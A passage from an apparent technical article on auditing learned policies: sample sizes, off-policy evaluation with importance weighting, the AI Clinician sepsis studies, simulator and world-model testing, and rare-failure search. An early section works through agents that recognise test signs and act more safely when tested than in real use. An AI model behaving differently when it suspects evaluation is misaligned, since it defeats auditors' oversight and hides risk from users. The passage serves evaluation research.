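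For a single important task, the auditor needs repeated runs, and six are too few. Even if all six succeed, the failure rate could still be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure, and the harness has to restore the same starting conditions before each run.

### When a model recognises a test

All these methods assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. But a language model's next action can depend on anything in its input, including signs of a test, such as an invented company, an unusually tidy task or a revealing file name. If the model has learned to act differently when such signs are present, auditors and users will observe different behaviour from the same policy. An X-ray classifier's inputs also change when it moves to a hospital with different scanners, but in an agent test the auditor's own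 set-up causes the change.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action in 0.1% of the runs it treats as tests and in 2% of all others. If it treats 95% of test runs and 5% of real runs as tests, the auditor will measure a rate of about 0.2%, while the rate in real runs is about 1.9%. More test runs would only narrow the margin of error around 0.2%.

Language models sometimes write during a test that they may be in one. Suppose a model does so in 480 of 500 test runs and takes no harmful action in any of the 500. It is hard to tell whether the suspicion caused the good behavior, because only 20 runs without stated suspicion remain for comparison. Even with no harmful actions in those 20, the true rate of harmful action in such runs could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. The 20 runs also may not represent real use, since a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

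Comparing runs in which the agent suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't can also mislead, because the scenarios that look most staged may be the ones that offer the strongest temptation. A better experiment gives the agent the same task twice and changes only the signs that it is a test, much as an auditor of a driving network might change only how long the car has been stationary. A difference in behaviour shows that those signs matter, but if there is no difference, the agent may still respond to signs the auditor did not think of. Connecting a test to real services makes it more realistic, but it is also risky because agents have affected real systems during tests.

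Auditors can also examine runs from ordinary use, where the agent encounters the cues in its users' work. But auditors cannot choose which situations those runs include, and dangerous ones may be rare.

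## Estimates from logged data

Hospitals, car makers and software companies keep records of ordinary use that show what doctors, drivers or an older policy did and what happened next. An auditor may have thousands of these records but no safe way yet to test a new policy. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how another would perform.

An auditor can test a new X-ray classifier on last year's images, but a policy that chooses drug doses is harder to test on past treatment records. Those records show only what happened after the dose the doctor gave, not what would have happened after a different one. An open-loop comparison of the policy's doses with the doctor's would measure how closely they agree, not the patient's chance of survival under the policy.

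### Weighting the logged runs

Suppose doctors choose at random between two drugs, giving drug A to 80% of patients and drug B to 20%. A new policy would give everyone drug B. Of 1,000 patients in the log, 200 received drug B, and 150 of those survived. Each patient who received drug B has a weight of five (1/0.2), and each patient who received drug A has a weight of zero, so the estimated survival rate under the new policy is 5 × 150 / 1,000, or 75%.

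*Importance sampling* extends this to runs with many decisions. Let π₀ be the old policy and π the new one. The probability of a particular run under π is

P(first state) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁, a₁) × π(a₂|s₂) × …

Here π(a|s) is the chance that the policy takes action a in state s, and the other factors describe how the patient or the road responds. Those factors are the same under both policies, so they cancel when the auditor divides the run's probability under π by its probability under π₀. The run's weight is therefore

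w = π(a₁|s₁)/π₀(a₁|s₁) × π(a₂|s₂)/π₀(a₂|s₂) × … × π(a_T|s_T)/π₀(a_T|s_T)

For N logged runs with results R₁ to R_N, the estimate is

(w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + w_N R_N) / N

If a run has probability p₀ under the old policy and p under the new one, the auditor weights its result R by p/p₀. The estimate is then correct on average, because the run contributes p₀ × (p/p₀) × R = pR, which is its share of the new policy's expected result. The auditor doesn't need a model of the patient, but does need the old policy's probabilities. A company that randomises its recommendations can record them, but nobody records the probability that a doctor would choose a certain dose, so the auditor has to estimate it from the treatment of similar patients.

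### The curse of horizon

Many learned policies are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. A logged run then gets a weight of zero if even one of its actions differs from the new policy's choice. If the logged action matches that choice with probability 0.9 at each step, a run of T steps remains usable with probability 0.9^T, and each usable run has a weight of 1/0.9^T. The last column of the table gives the number of logged runs needed to get about 400 usable ones, enough to estimate a survival rate to within about 5 percentage points.

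| Steps in the run | Usable runs | Weight of each | Logged runs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 2.9 | 1,150 |
| 50 | 0.5% | 194 | 78,000 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 37,600 | 15 million |

A lane-keeping car that takes 1,000 steps would need a much closer match between its policy's actions and the logged ones. Even with a 0.99 chance of agreement at each step, only about one logged run in 23,000 would match throughout and remain in the estimate.

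In *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) named this problem the *curse of horizon*. The variance of the weights can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even for policies that choose at random, whose weights need not be zero. An auditor can measure the loss of information with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². If one run has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the hundred runs carry about as much information as four equally weighted ones.

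### Ways to reduce the variance

The simplest fix is to divide by the sum of the weights instead of by N. Suppose 65 of 10,000 fifty-step runs match the new policy, when the auditor expected 52, and all 65 patients survive. The original formula gives a survival rate of 126%, while the self-normalised version gives 100%. The self-normalised estimate always stays within the range of the observed results, but it is biased in small samples.

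*Per-step weighting* multiplies the reward at step t only by the ratios up to step t, because later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. In the example above, the estimate of the reward at step 10 could use 35% of the runs, even if the runs last 50 steps. This works well when rewards arrive throughout a run, but it doesn't help with an outcome such as survival, which is measured at the end.

The auditor can also estimate the new policy's results without weights, by fitting a *value model* that predicts the result of the rest of a run from the current state and action, then averaging its predictions for the actions the new policy would take. These estimates vary much less from sample to sample than weighted ones, but they depend on the model being accurate for those actions, including ones that rarely appear in the log. If the model has the wrong form, a larger sample does not correct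 the error.

*Doubly robust* estimators start from the value model's prediction and use the weights only to correct its errors. For a single decision, each patient contributes

(prediction for the new policy's action) + w × (actual result − prediction for the logged action)

Suppose a model predicts that 70% of patients will survive if given a drug, and the new policy would treat everyone. Doctors treated 50 of 100 similar patients, and 40 of those 50 survived. Each treated patient has a weight of 2 because doctors treated half the patients. Their survival rate was 10 points higher than predicted, so the correction averages 10 points over all 100 patients and the doubly robust estimate is 80%. If the auditor wrongly believed that doctors treat only 40% of such patients, each weight would be 2.5. Plain importance sampling would then give an estimate of 100%, but the doubly robust estimate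 would be 82.5%. If the model were correct, the correction would average zero whatever the weights.

Jiang and Li extended the method to runs of many decisions in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015). The corrections still involve products of ratios, so the curse of horizon still applies in long runs unless the model's errors are small.

Liu and colleagues avoid multiplying the action ratios over a whole run. They weight each step by d_π(s)/d_π₀(s), the ratio of how often the new and old policies visit the state, times the ratio for the single action taken there. Their example is a circle of states on which the old policy usually moves clockwise and the new one anticlockwise. If each moves in its preferred direction 90% of the time, the variance of the ordinary weight, the product of the action ratios, exceeds a billion after 10 steps. In the long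 run each policy visits all states equally often, so the state ratio is 1 and the new weight is always either 9 or 1/9, however long the run.

The auditor has to estimate the state ratios. For long-run averages, Liu and colleagues use a balance condition. The previous state's ratio is multiplied by the action ratio for each logged step into a state, and the average of these products must equal that state's ratio. They search for ratios that satisfy this condition as closely as possible. The method assumes that the recorded state contains everything relevant to what happens next, and that the old policy visits every state the new one would. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) adds a value model, so the estimate can be accurate if either the ratios or the value model is accurate.

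### Unrecorded causes and untried actions

These repairs assume that the log contains every factor that influenced both the action and the result. Suppose half of a hospital's patients look very ill, but nobody records this. Doctors give a drug to 80% of these patients and to 20% of the others. The drug raises survival from 50% to 60% in the first group and from 90% to 95% in the second. Overall, 77.5% of patients would therefore survive if everyone were treated, and 70% if no one were. In the log, though, survival is 67% among treated patients and 82% among untreated patients, because doctors mostly treated the sicker ones. Importance sampling would give the same wrong figures, and more data would only make the auditor more confident in them.

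Records of stopped treatment can mislead in the same way. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) studies records in which doctors withdrew blood-pressure drugs from dying patients to give them comfort care. The records do not label this change of purpose, so a policy trained on them can learn to withdraw the drugs from very sick patients who might still recover. Comparing the policy's doses with the doctors' does not reveal the fault, because the policy is copying what they did.

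Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* that no statistical test can establish that a log contains every factor that influenced both the decisions and their outcomes. An auditor has to ask people who know the work what they consider when making decisions. Alternatively, the calculation can allow for some hidden influence. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) develops a value model that does this and applies it to intensive-care data, where the doctors probably used information missing from the database.

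The log must also include the actions that the new policy would take. If an older driving policy always braked at amber lights, its log contains no evidence about driving through them. A value model will still estimate a value for driving through, and training can produce a policy that relies on that unsupported estimate. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all such patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, while minimal treatment had almost no recorded failures because it had rarely been tried.

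### Comparisons with a known answer

To check an estimator, researchers need to know how the new policy actually performs. Ordinary logs cannot provide this information, so researchers use synthetic or partly synthetic data, as *Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (2026) explains.

*When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) compares six estimators with a reference value on tasks where a policy chooses a fixed number of equal-cost cases. The six are a value model, importance sampling, its self-normalised version, a doubly robust estimator and two hybrids with adjustable settings. When the data determined those settings, each hybrid reduced to the simpler estimator it was based on. One hybrid mixes some uniform random choice into the old policy's probabilities, and its typical relative error was within 0.001 of plain importance sampling's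 on every dataset. More elaborate estimators therefore don't always improve on simple ones. The tasks involved only one-step decisions, so the benchmark does not test how well the estimators work on long runs.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag (2019) trained a policy on multi-step runs from a simple sepsis simulator. They left the simulated patients' glucose levels and diabetes status out of the training data. Self-normalised importance sampling and a fitted model both gave optimistic estimates of the policy's performance, but the policy did poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

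### The AI Clinician

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure caused by an infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, which are drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Nobody is sure how much of each to give, and intensive-care units have large sets of records, so researchers have studied sepsis more than most other uses of off-policy evaluation.

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018), Komorowski, Celi and colleagues trained a policy on 80% of 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital. They divided up to 72 hours of each stay into four-hour steps, grouped patients' measurements into 750 states, and let the policy choose among 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. Each stay scored +100 if the patient survived and −100 if not, discounted by 1% per step.

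Komorowski and colleagues built 500 versions of their policy and kept the one with the best lower confidence bound on the held-out Boston data. Choosing the highest of many estimates tends to select one that is too high by chance. If 500 equally good policies had independent estimates with a standard error of 5 points, the highest would be about 15 points too high on average. They therefore tested the chosen policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its median value, estimated by self-normalised importance sampling, was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors.

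The policy's estimated score of 84.5 is hard to believe. In the second database, 16.4% of patients died in hospital, which would give the doctors an average score of about 67 before discounting. Discounting lowers this to 56.9. With the same discount, a policy that saved every patient would score about 85, so a score of 84.5 would mean almost no deaths, unless the policy's runs were much shorter and therefore discounted less.

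The weights may be part of the reason. Komorowski and colleagues evaluated a softened policy, which took its recommended action 99% of the time and other actions 1% of the time, to avoid discarding every run with a disagreement. If that 1% is spread evenly over the 24 other combinations, the recommended action is about 2,400 times as likely as any one of them. All runs stay in the calculation, but a run with even one disagreement usually gets very little weight. The result also depended on how patients were grouped to estimate the doctors' probabilities. The lower bound for the AI policy was above the upper bound for the doctors in only 66.4% of 500 groupings of the Boston data.

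Komorowski and colleagues tried to account for comfort care by excluding patients who had received vasopressors, were off them at the end of the recorded period, and died within the next 24 hours. Because this rule applies only to patients who died, it may also remove deaths caused by stopping the drugs.

### How many patients supported the estimate

Earlier in 2018, Gottesman and colleagues, including three of the AI Clinician's developers, had tested a similar policy on the same Boston database. The test set contained 3,855 patients, but on average the doctors' treatment matched the policy at every step for only 25 of them. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour steps, compared with 13 for the whole group. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action in each state matched the treatment of only 167 patients.

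In this study, importance sampling without self-normalisation gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to +100. A fitted model gave about 70, although, with the study's discounting, a score of 50 already meant no deaths. One self-normalised estimator ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all the others, including the doctors'. Only patients who had needed neither treatment had records that matched this policy, and they were less ill to begin with.

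The policy was also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues grouped the patients into 100 states, then repeated the grouping from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices, so an audit of one version would reveal little about another, even though both came from the same data and algorithm.

Komorowski and colleagues reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the doses their policy recommended. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own policy, for a policy that chose doses at random, and for one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so the recommendations of any policy that mostly recommends small doses will be closer to the actual doses for patients who survive.

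They advise auditors to examine the distribution of the weights, report how many patients effectively support an estimate, and ask clinicians to check the policy's recommendations. They also advise evaluating only policies close to what doctors already do. Logged data can therefore help doctors choose among existing practices, but it provides little evidence about a treatment plan that no one has tried.

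### A newer rule for vasopressin

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower decision of when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor for patients already receiving norepinephrine. They trained a rule on 3,608 patients and tested it on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while doctors started it in 31%. Self-normalised importance sampling estimated the rule's advantage at 31 points, with a 95% interval from 15 to 52. In a smaller test group from the original hospitals, the interval ran from −48 to 129.

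In a separate analysis that adjusted for recorded differences between patients, treatment that agreed with the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death. The study is larger and more careful than the early ones, but this result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they gave equal weight to each part of the reward. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it changed both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by a little over 45%. The data did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control.

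Kalimouttou and colleagues used only past records, and they call for randomised trials before doctors use the rule. The review *Transforming sepsis management* (2025) wrongly describes their work as a prospective validation in real intensive-care units.

### Tests on new patients

The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor, on average, than doctors gave. Peake, Macdonald and colleagues (2026), in *Vasopressors or Fluids in Early Septic Shock*, tested a strategy in that direction by randomising 1,000 patients to either less fluid and earlier vasopressors or more fluid and later vasopressors. The first group received about 1.1 litres less fluid in the first 24 hours. Patients in both groups spent a median of 76 of the next 90 days alive and out of hospital, and the 95% interval for the difference was −2.7 to 2.7 days. Fluid on the lungs occurred in 0.6% of the first group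 and 5.0% of the second.

The trial is evidence against the idea that the AI Clinician's very high estimated value comes from its general preference for vasopressors over fluid. The trial did not test the AI Clinician itself, which adjusts doses to each patient every four hours and might help some patients even if a general shift toward vasopressors does not help on average. Randomisation also solves the problem of unrecorded causes, because assigning treatment by chance balances the groups, on average, even for factors nobody measured.

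The AI Clinician's developers planned to test it in stages. In *shadow mode*, the system processes data from current patients, but the doctors treating them do not see its recommendations. This can reveal software faults and dangerous suggestions, but it is still an open-loop test. A later study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, was designed to run the system at the bedside in four intensive-care units to prepare for a large randomised trial. Its registry entry, last updated in February 2023, lists its status as unknown.

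A bedside test would also measure how doctors respond to a policy's advice, which an estimate for the policy alone leaves out. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first scored an AI system's recommendations on the records of 6,928 patients. The recommendations were better than the doctors' decisions overall but significantly worse in complex cases. They then gave 228 critical-care physicians six complex decisions to make. Physicians who saw simple recommendations chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, whereas always following the advice would have achieved only 31.8%. In use, the doctor's response to the advice determines the patient's treatment, and logs recorded before the system's introduction contain no examples of that response.

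## Tests in simulators and learned world models

A simulator can calculate what would happen after an action that isn't in any log, so an auditor can test a policy in closed loop without harming anyone. The results apply to the real world only as far as the simulator responds to the policy the way the real world would.

### A simulated run, step by step

For the lane-keeping car, a simulated run works as follows:

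1. The auditor chooses a starting state, often from a recorded drive. It includes the positions and speeds of the car and everything around it.
2. The simulator draws the image that the car's camera would produce.
3. The policy receives the image and returns a steering angle.
4. A physics model calculates where the car will be a tenth of a second later, and a traffic model moves the other road users.
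5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the car crashes, finishes the route or runs out of time.
6. A program scores the run.

The auditor runs the policy in the simulator from many randomly chosen starting states and reports the share of runs that fail. The runs are independent, so the usual formula gives a margin of error for that share. This margin covers only chance variation inside the simulator, not the difference between the simulator and the road, which engineers call the *sim-to-real gap*.

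### Replayed and reactive traffic

In *replayed* traffic, the other vehicles repeat their movements from a recorded drive, whatever the tested car does. In *reactive* traffic, a program moves them in response to the tested car. NAVSIM uses replayed traffic, Bench2Drive uses reactive traffic, and nuPlan offers both.

Replayed traffic can make a safe policy fail. Suppose the tested car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. In the recording, both drivers went through an amber light, but the tested policy brakes gently for it, at 2 m/s². The car behind keeps its recorded speed, so the gap after t seconds is 20 − t² metres. The cars collide after about 4.5 seconds, by which time almost any real driver would have slowed down.

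A benchmark can avoid this false failure by not counting rear-end collisions, but it would then also not penalize a car that brakes hard for no reason. Replayed traffic can hide other faults. If a recorded driver braked to let the human merge, the same gap opens for the tested car, even if that car merges much more aggressively than the human did.

Reactive traffic can make a dangerous policy pass. Suppose the policy mistakes a shadow for an obstacle and brakes at 8 m/s², which stops the car in 25 metres. A car following 20 metres behind then has 45 metres to stop. If the simulated driver brakes just as hard with no delay, that car also stops in 25 metres, and the program scores the run as safe. A human who takes 1.5 seconds to react would travel 30 metres before braking and need 55 metres in all, so the cars would collide.

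Dauner and colleagues tested seven planners on nuPlan, and each planner's score differed by at most four points between replayed and reactive traffic. Even when the averages are this close, false passes and false failures may be canceling out. An auditor can run each scenario with both kinds of traffic and inspect the ones in which the verdict changes.

### How a simulator's errors accumulate

A simulator can be wrong about what the policy sees, how objects move and what other people do, and these errors affect one another. If the simulated tyres grip too well, the car leaves a bend a few centimetres closer to the centre of its lane than it would in reality. The next image shows this better position, so the policy steers less. A simulated oncoming driver who reacts to the car's position also has less reason to move aside. After several seconds, the simulated car may be in a situation the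 real car would never have met.

The proof of the T²ε bound also works for simulators. If the same policy starts from the same state in the simulator and in reality, and the simulator has probability ε of producing a different next state at each step, the chance of any difference within T steps is at most Tε. The simulated and real success rates therefore differ by at most Tε. If ε is 1% and the differences are independent, 22% of 25-step runs and 55% of 80-step runs contain at least one difference.

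This calculation suits errors that either happen or don't, such as an object vanishing. Small errors in position happen at every step, so ε is 1 and the bound is useless. The effect of these errors then depends on the policy. A policy that steers back to the centre of the lane also removes some of the simulator's error, while one that enlarges its own deviations also enlarges that error. A simulator can therefore be accurate for one policy and inaccurate for another on the same road.

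### Checking a simulator against real trials

To check a simulator, researchers run several policies both in the simulator and in reality, then compare the success rates. They use three kinds of measure:

- *Correlation.* Pearson's r, as in the driving studies, compares the two sets of success rates.
- *Ranking.* The mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, measures how serious the simulator's ranking errors are. For each policy, researchers find the pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order and take the largest real difference in success rate among them. MMRV is the average of these differences over all policies, so 0 is perfect.
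- *Bias.* The average difference between simulated and real success rates shows whether the simulator is too optimistic or too pessimistic. The average size of the error, ignoring its sign, shows how far off a typical estimate is.

A simulator can be perfect on the first two measures and still give the wrong success rates. Suppose four policies succeed in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of real trials, and the simulator gives 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%. Then r is 1 and MMRV is 0, but the estimates are 25 percentage points too high on average, and the worst policy appears to succeed three times as often as it does. A developer could use this simulator to choose the best policy, but an auditor could not use its raw scores to decide whether that policy is good enough.

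Zhang, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions*, checked a physics-based simulator in this way. A robot arm had to pack a plush toy into a small box, thread a rope through a clip, and push a T-shaped block to a target. They drew the scenes with *Gaussian splatting*, which represents a scene as many small coloured blobs fitted to a phone scan, so that it can be drawn from any angle. They modelled each object as small masses joined by springs, and adjusted the stiffness of the toy's and the rope's springs until the simulated object moved as it did in a video of a person handling it.

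The researchers trained four kinds of policy on real demonstrations only. They tested versions from different stages of training in the simulator and in reality, using the same starting positions in both. The table gives r, with MMRV in brackets. IsaacLab, a general-purpose robot simulator, could not simulate the plush toy stably.

| Simulator | Toy packing | Rope routing | Block pushing |
|---|---|---|---|
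| Full version | 0.94 (0.08) | 0.90 (0.17) | 0.92 (0.11) |
| Without colour correction | 0.81 (0.20) | 0.71 (0.34) | 0.53 (0.35) |
| With less accurate physics | 0.69 (0.24) | 0.83 (0.25) | 0.91 (0.10) |
| IsaacLab | – | 0.24 (0.27) | 0.65 (0.20) |

The most damaging error depended on the task. In block pushing, wrong colours changed how the robot pushed the block and reduced r from 0.92 to 0.53, while wrong friction made almost no difference. In toy packing, the physics mattered more. MMRV can also mislead on its own. In the rope task, IsaacLab had a better MMRV than the version without colour correction but a much lower correlation. Zhang and colleagues explain that nearly all policies had low success rates in IsaacLab, so there were fewer pairs of policies to rank in the wrong order.

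Each policy had only 16 to 27 real trials per task. If a policy succeeds in 10 of 20 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 27% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues also ran 200 simulated trials per policy, which made the simulated success rates more precise but not the real ones. The lowest correlation was still about 0.90.

They also replayed the commands from real runs in the simulator. The policy was not choosing the actions, so wrong colours could not affect them, and any disagreement came from the physics or the starting positions. In rope routing, 74% of the 405 real runs succeeded, as did 75% of the replays. Despite the similar rates, 52 runs ended differently in the simulator, where 28 real failures succeeded and 24 real successes failed. The simulator therefore missed more than a quarter of the 105 real failures, which can't be seen from the overall success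 rates.

Matched runs like these can correct a simulator's bias. The auditor runs a policy many times in the simulator, then adds to the average result the average difference between real and simulated results in a smaller set of matched runs. Doubly robust estimators correct a value model in a similar way. If simulated and real results agreed as well as they did in the rope-routing replays, each real run would give as much information as at most about 1.5 real runs without the simulator. The gain would probably be smaller in closed loop, where the policy's actions in the two runs can also diverge.

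### World models as test environments

The soft-body simulator needed a scan of each scene and separate work on each object. A *world model* avoids most of this work. It learns from recordings to predict the next camera images, given past images and the robot's action. In a closed-loop test, only the first images are real. The policy chooses an action, the world model generates the images that follow, and the policy uses them to choose its next action.

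In *ProWorld*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) built a world model that generates views from several cameras together with the robot's joint positions, because many policies need both. They tested three policies on four tasks, and the 12 simulated success rates had a correlation of 0.95 with the real ones. In the same test, the correlations for two other world models, Cosmos 3 Nano and Ctrl-World, were 0.67 and 0.33.

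ProWorld also describes a version trained without simulated failures. These failures are successful runs replayed in a physics simulator with the arm slightly out of position, so that the gripper misses the object. Adding them raised the correlation only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it changed the scores of weak policies more. According to the lines fitted to the results, a policy that succeeds in 10% of real trials would score 26% in the version without failures and 19% in the version with them. An auditor who looked only at the correlation would see little of this improvement, and would miss that the better version still reports nearly twice the policy's real success rate.

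ProWorld's correlation has several limits. The real success rates come from only 200 runs, or about 17 for each combination of policy and task. The team had also fine-tuned the world model on real recordings of the same robot doing the same tasks, so the result does not show how well the model would work in a new setting. The 12 points also combine differences between policies with differences between tasks. A world model that scored all three policies equally within each task could still reach a high correlation if some tasks were much easier than others.

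The optimistic bias is common. In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026) found strong correlations between policies' scores in the world model and in reality on four tasks, but on three of them policies tended to score slightly higher in the world model. The starting scenes came from the world model's own training distribution, which probably made the test easier. The team had also added small amounts of noise to the past frames during training to limit accumulating errors, so that the model learned to tolerate its own imperfect predictions.

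Learned world models can overestimate a policy's success, partly because most robot recordings show successful demonstrations. The recordings often show an object rising after the gripper closes and lifts, but rarely show the gripper closing on nothing. A world model trained on them may therefore generate video of the object rising even when the gripper has missed it. In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such errors by altering recorded actions in 160 test cases and asking people to inspect the generated videos. Their model produced an implausible interaction in 48% of cases. They then trained it further with a second model that penalised visible defects, and the rate fell to 6%. This evaluation did not test whether the world model could estimate a policy's success rate.

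Another remedy is to record more varied behaviour. Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *PlayWorld*, let a robot play with objects for 30 hours in total, mostly without supervision, which produced many slips, collisions and missed grasps. They then tested 18 policies, each with 20 real runs and 50 runs in the world model, and found a correlation of 0.88 between the real and world-model results. World models trained on data collected by people did worse, and false successes were their most common error.

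### A test with recorded actions

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest correlation among these studies, 0.983, but it used a different kind of test. It compared six policies over 90 matched sessions each, using a world model called HF-WM, and found an average error of 2.4 points and an MMRV of 0.002. For each session, HF-WM received the first image and the sequence of actions the policy had already taken. It generated a video from them, and a language model judged whether the task had succeeded.

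The policy never saw the generated images and could not react to them, so this is not a closed-loop test of the policy. HF-WM fed its own frames back into its later predictions, so its visual errors could accumulate, but those errors could not change the policy's actions. The recorded actions may also reveal the result. If a robot misses a cup and reaches for it again, the recorded sequence includes the second reach even if the generated video doesn't show the miss.

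The experiment is closer to the replay of commands in the soft-body study. It is good evidence that HF-WM can predict the outcome of a known series of actions, but it doesn't show that HF-WM could replace real trials of a new policy, because the auditor would first have to run that policy to obtain its actions.

### Whether the failures match

A world model can predict the right outcome for the wrong reason. To account for this, *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scores generated runs on four levels. A run scores 3 if it has the same outcome as the real one and shows it faithfully, and 2 if the outcome is right but the video contains errors such as distorted objects or impossible collisions. Runs with the wrong outcome score 1 or 0. The study found that how accurately a world model follows the policy's actions over a long run matters more for evaluation than how realistic its frames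 look.

*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven world models reproduce the way policies fail. In the main experiment, the physics simulator RoboTwin stood in for the real world. Five policies attempted 20 tasks, 50 times each, first in RoboTwin and then in the world models. The researchers also repeated the RoboTwin runs to see what scores a perfect copy of the simulator would get.

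The correlation across the five policies was calculated for each task, then averaged over tasks, so differences in difficulty between tasks could not raise the result. The repeated RoboTwin runs reached 0.94 for success rates. The best world model, DW05, reached 0.60, and the others ranged from −0.31 to 0.26. The world models' correlations are far below ProWorld's 0.95, but the world models, tasks and policies were also different.

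DW05 was much worse at showing where policies fail. Its correlation for the stage at which failures occurred was 0.05, compared with 0.90 for the repeated runs. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of its RoboTwin runs and while placing it in 16%. In the world model DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would try to improve placing, although grasping was the main problem.

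WorldFailBench also includes 60 pairs of scenes that differ only slightly but in which a policy's success rate differs sharply. In one pair, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees reduced a policy's success in RoboTwin from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven world models predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 points. Over all the pairs, 400 of 420 predictions understated the change. The world models therefore made policies look less sensitive to small changes than they were, which is a serious error for an auditor trying to find the conditions in which a policy is safe.

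These results show that a success-rate correlation is poor evidence about the causes of failure, even with thousands of runs to compare. The results measure the world models' agreement with another simulator, so they don't show how closely the models match a real robot.

### Rare events and unfamiliar policies

A correlation across policies says almost nothing about rare dangerous events. Suppose a robot injures someone in one run in 10,000. If a simulator never produced this injury, the policy's success rate would change by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to affect the correlation. The real trials are also too few to reveal the omission. The PlayWorld comparison used 360 real runs, and if none of them contained a dangerous event, the true average rate could still be as high as 0.8% at 95% confidence. An auditor would need about 100,000 real runs to observe ten injuries at a rate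 of one in 10,000.

Running more simulations does not reveal dangers that the simulator leaves out. If a car completes a million simulated drives without a collision, the auditor can be 95% confident that its collision rate in the simulator is below about three in a million. But if the simulator does not reproduce glare, and low sun blinds the real camera and causes a collision on one drive in 10,000, the real rate is more than 30 times that limit. To find such gaps, the auditor has to test the parts of the simulator that affect safety, for example by comparing simulated and real images of scenes in low sun.

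A simulator that is accurate for one set of policies may also be wrong for another. A new policy may handle objects in ways that the simulator's developers never checked or that are rare in a world model's training data. Yin and colleagues found that, in such cases, world models trained on data collected by people tended to predict familiar outcomes or unrealistic movements. A much better policy can cause the same problem, because it may reach later stages of a task that earlier policies seldom reached.

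The risk is greater if developers train the policy in the simulator. Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to improve policies inside their world model, and real-world success rose by up to 65%. When they did the same in a world model trained on human demonstrations, the policy learned to exploit the model's errors, and its real-world success fell. Search algorithms that look for failures in a simulator can also exploit its errors, by finding crashes that could not happen on a road. An auditor should therefore compare the simulator with new real-world runs of the policy under test, preferably ones the developers did not use to train the policy or the simulator.

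## Deliberate searches for failures

An auditor who runs a good policy from randomly chosen starting points will mostly watch it succeed. If serious failures are rare, the auditor can usually find them faster by having a program search for weather, traffic or opponents that make the policy fail.

### The cost of random testing

Suppose a policy fails in a fraction p of its runs, and the auditor estimates p by counting failures in N random runs. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, give the number of runs needed for a relative error of ε:

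N ≈ 1/(pε²)

Estimating a failure rate of one in a million with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 million runs. That many runs would contain about 100 failures, and a count of 100 typically varies by about 10. If each run took ten seconds on one processor, the test would last about 32 years. Showing only that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million runs without a failure, but the auditor has to start again whenever the developers change the policy.

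Random testing takes many runs even when failures are much more common. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of about 3.6 in 10,000 for Go2, a four-legged robot. At that rate, an auditor would need about 2,800 runs on average to see one failure and 280,000 to see a hundred. Fifty runs would have less than a 2% chance of including a failure.

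### Altered inputs and sequences of disturbances

An attack on a classifier usually alters one input. The attacker changes an image's pixels until the label is wrong, keeping the changes small enough that the image stays plausible. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) applied this kind of attack to policies that play Atari games. According to MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack*, changing a single pixel in the video frames could make a policy reliably lose at Pong. Adam Gleave, a researcher who later studied other attacks on policies, told the magazine that he doubted attackers could make such changes in practice.

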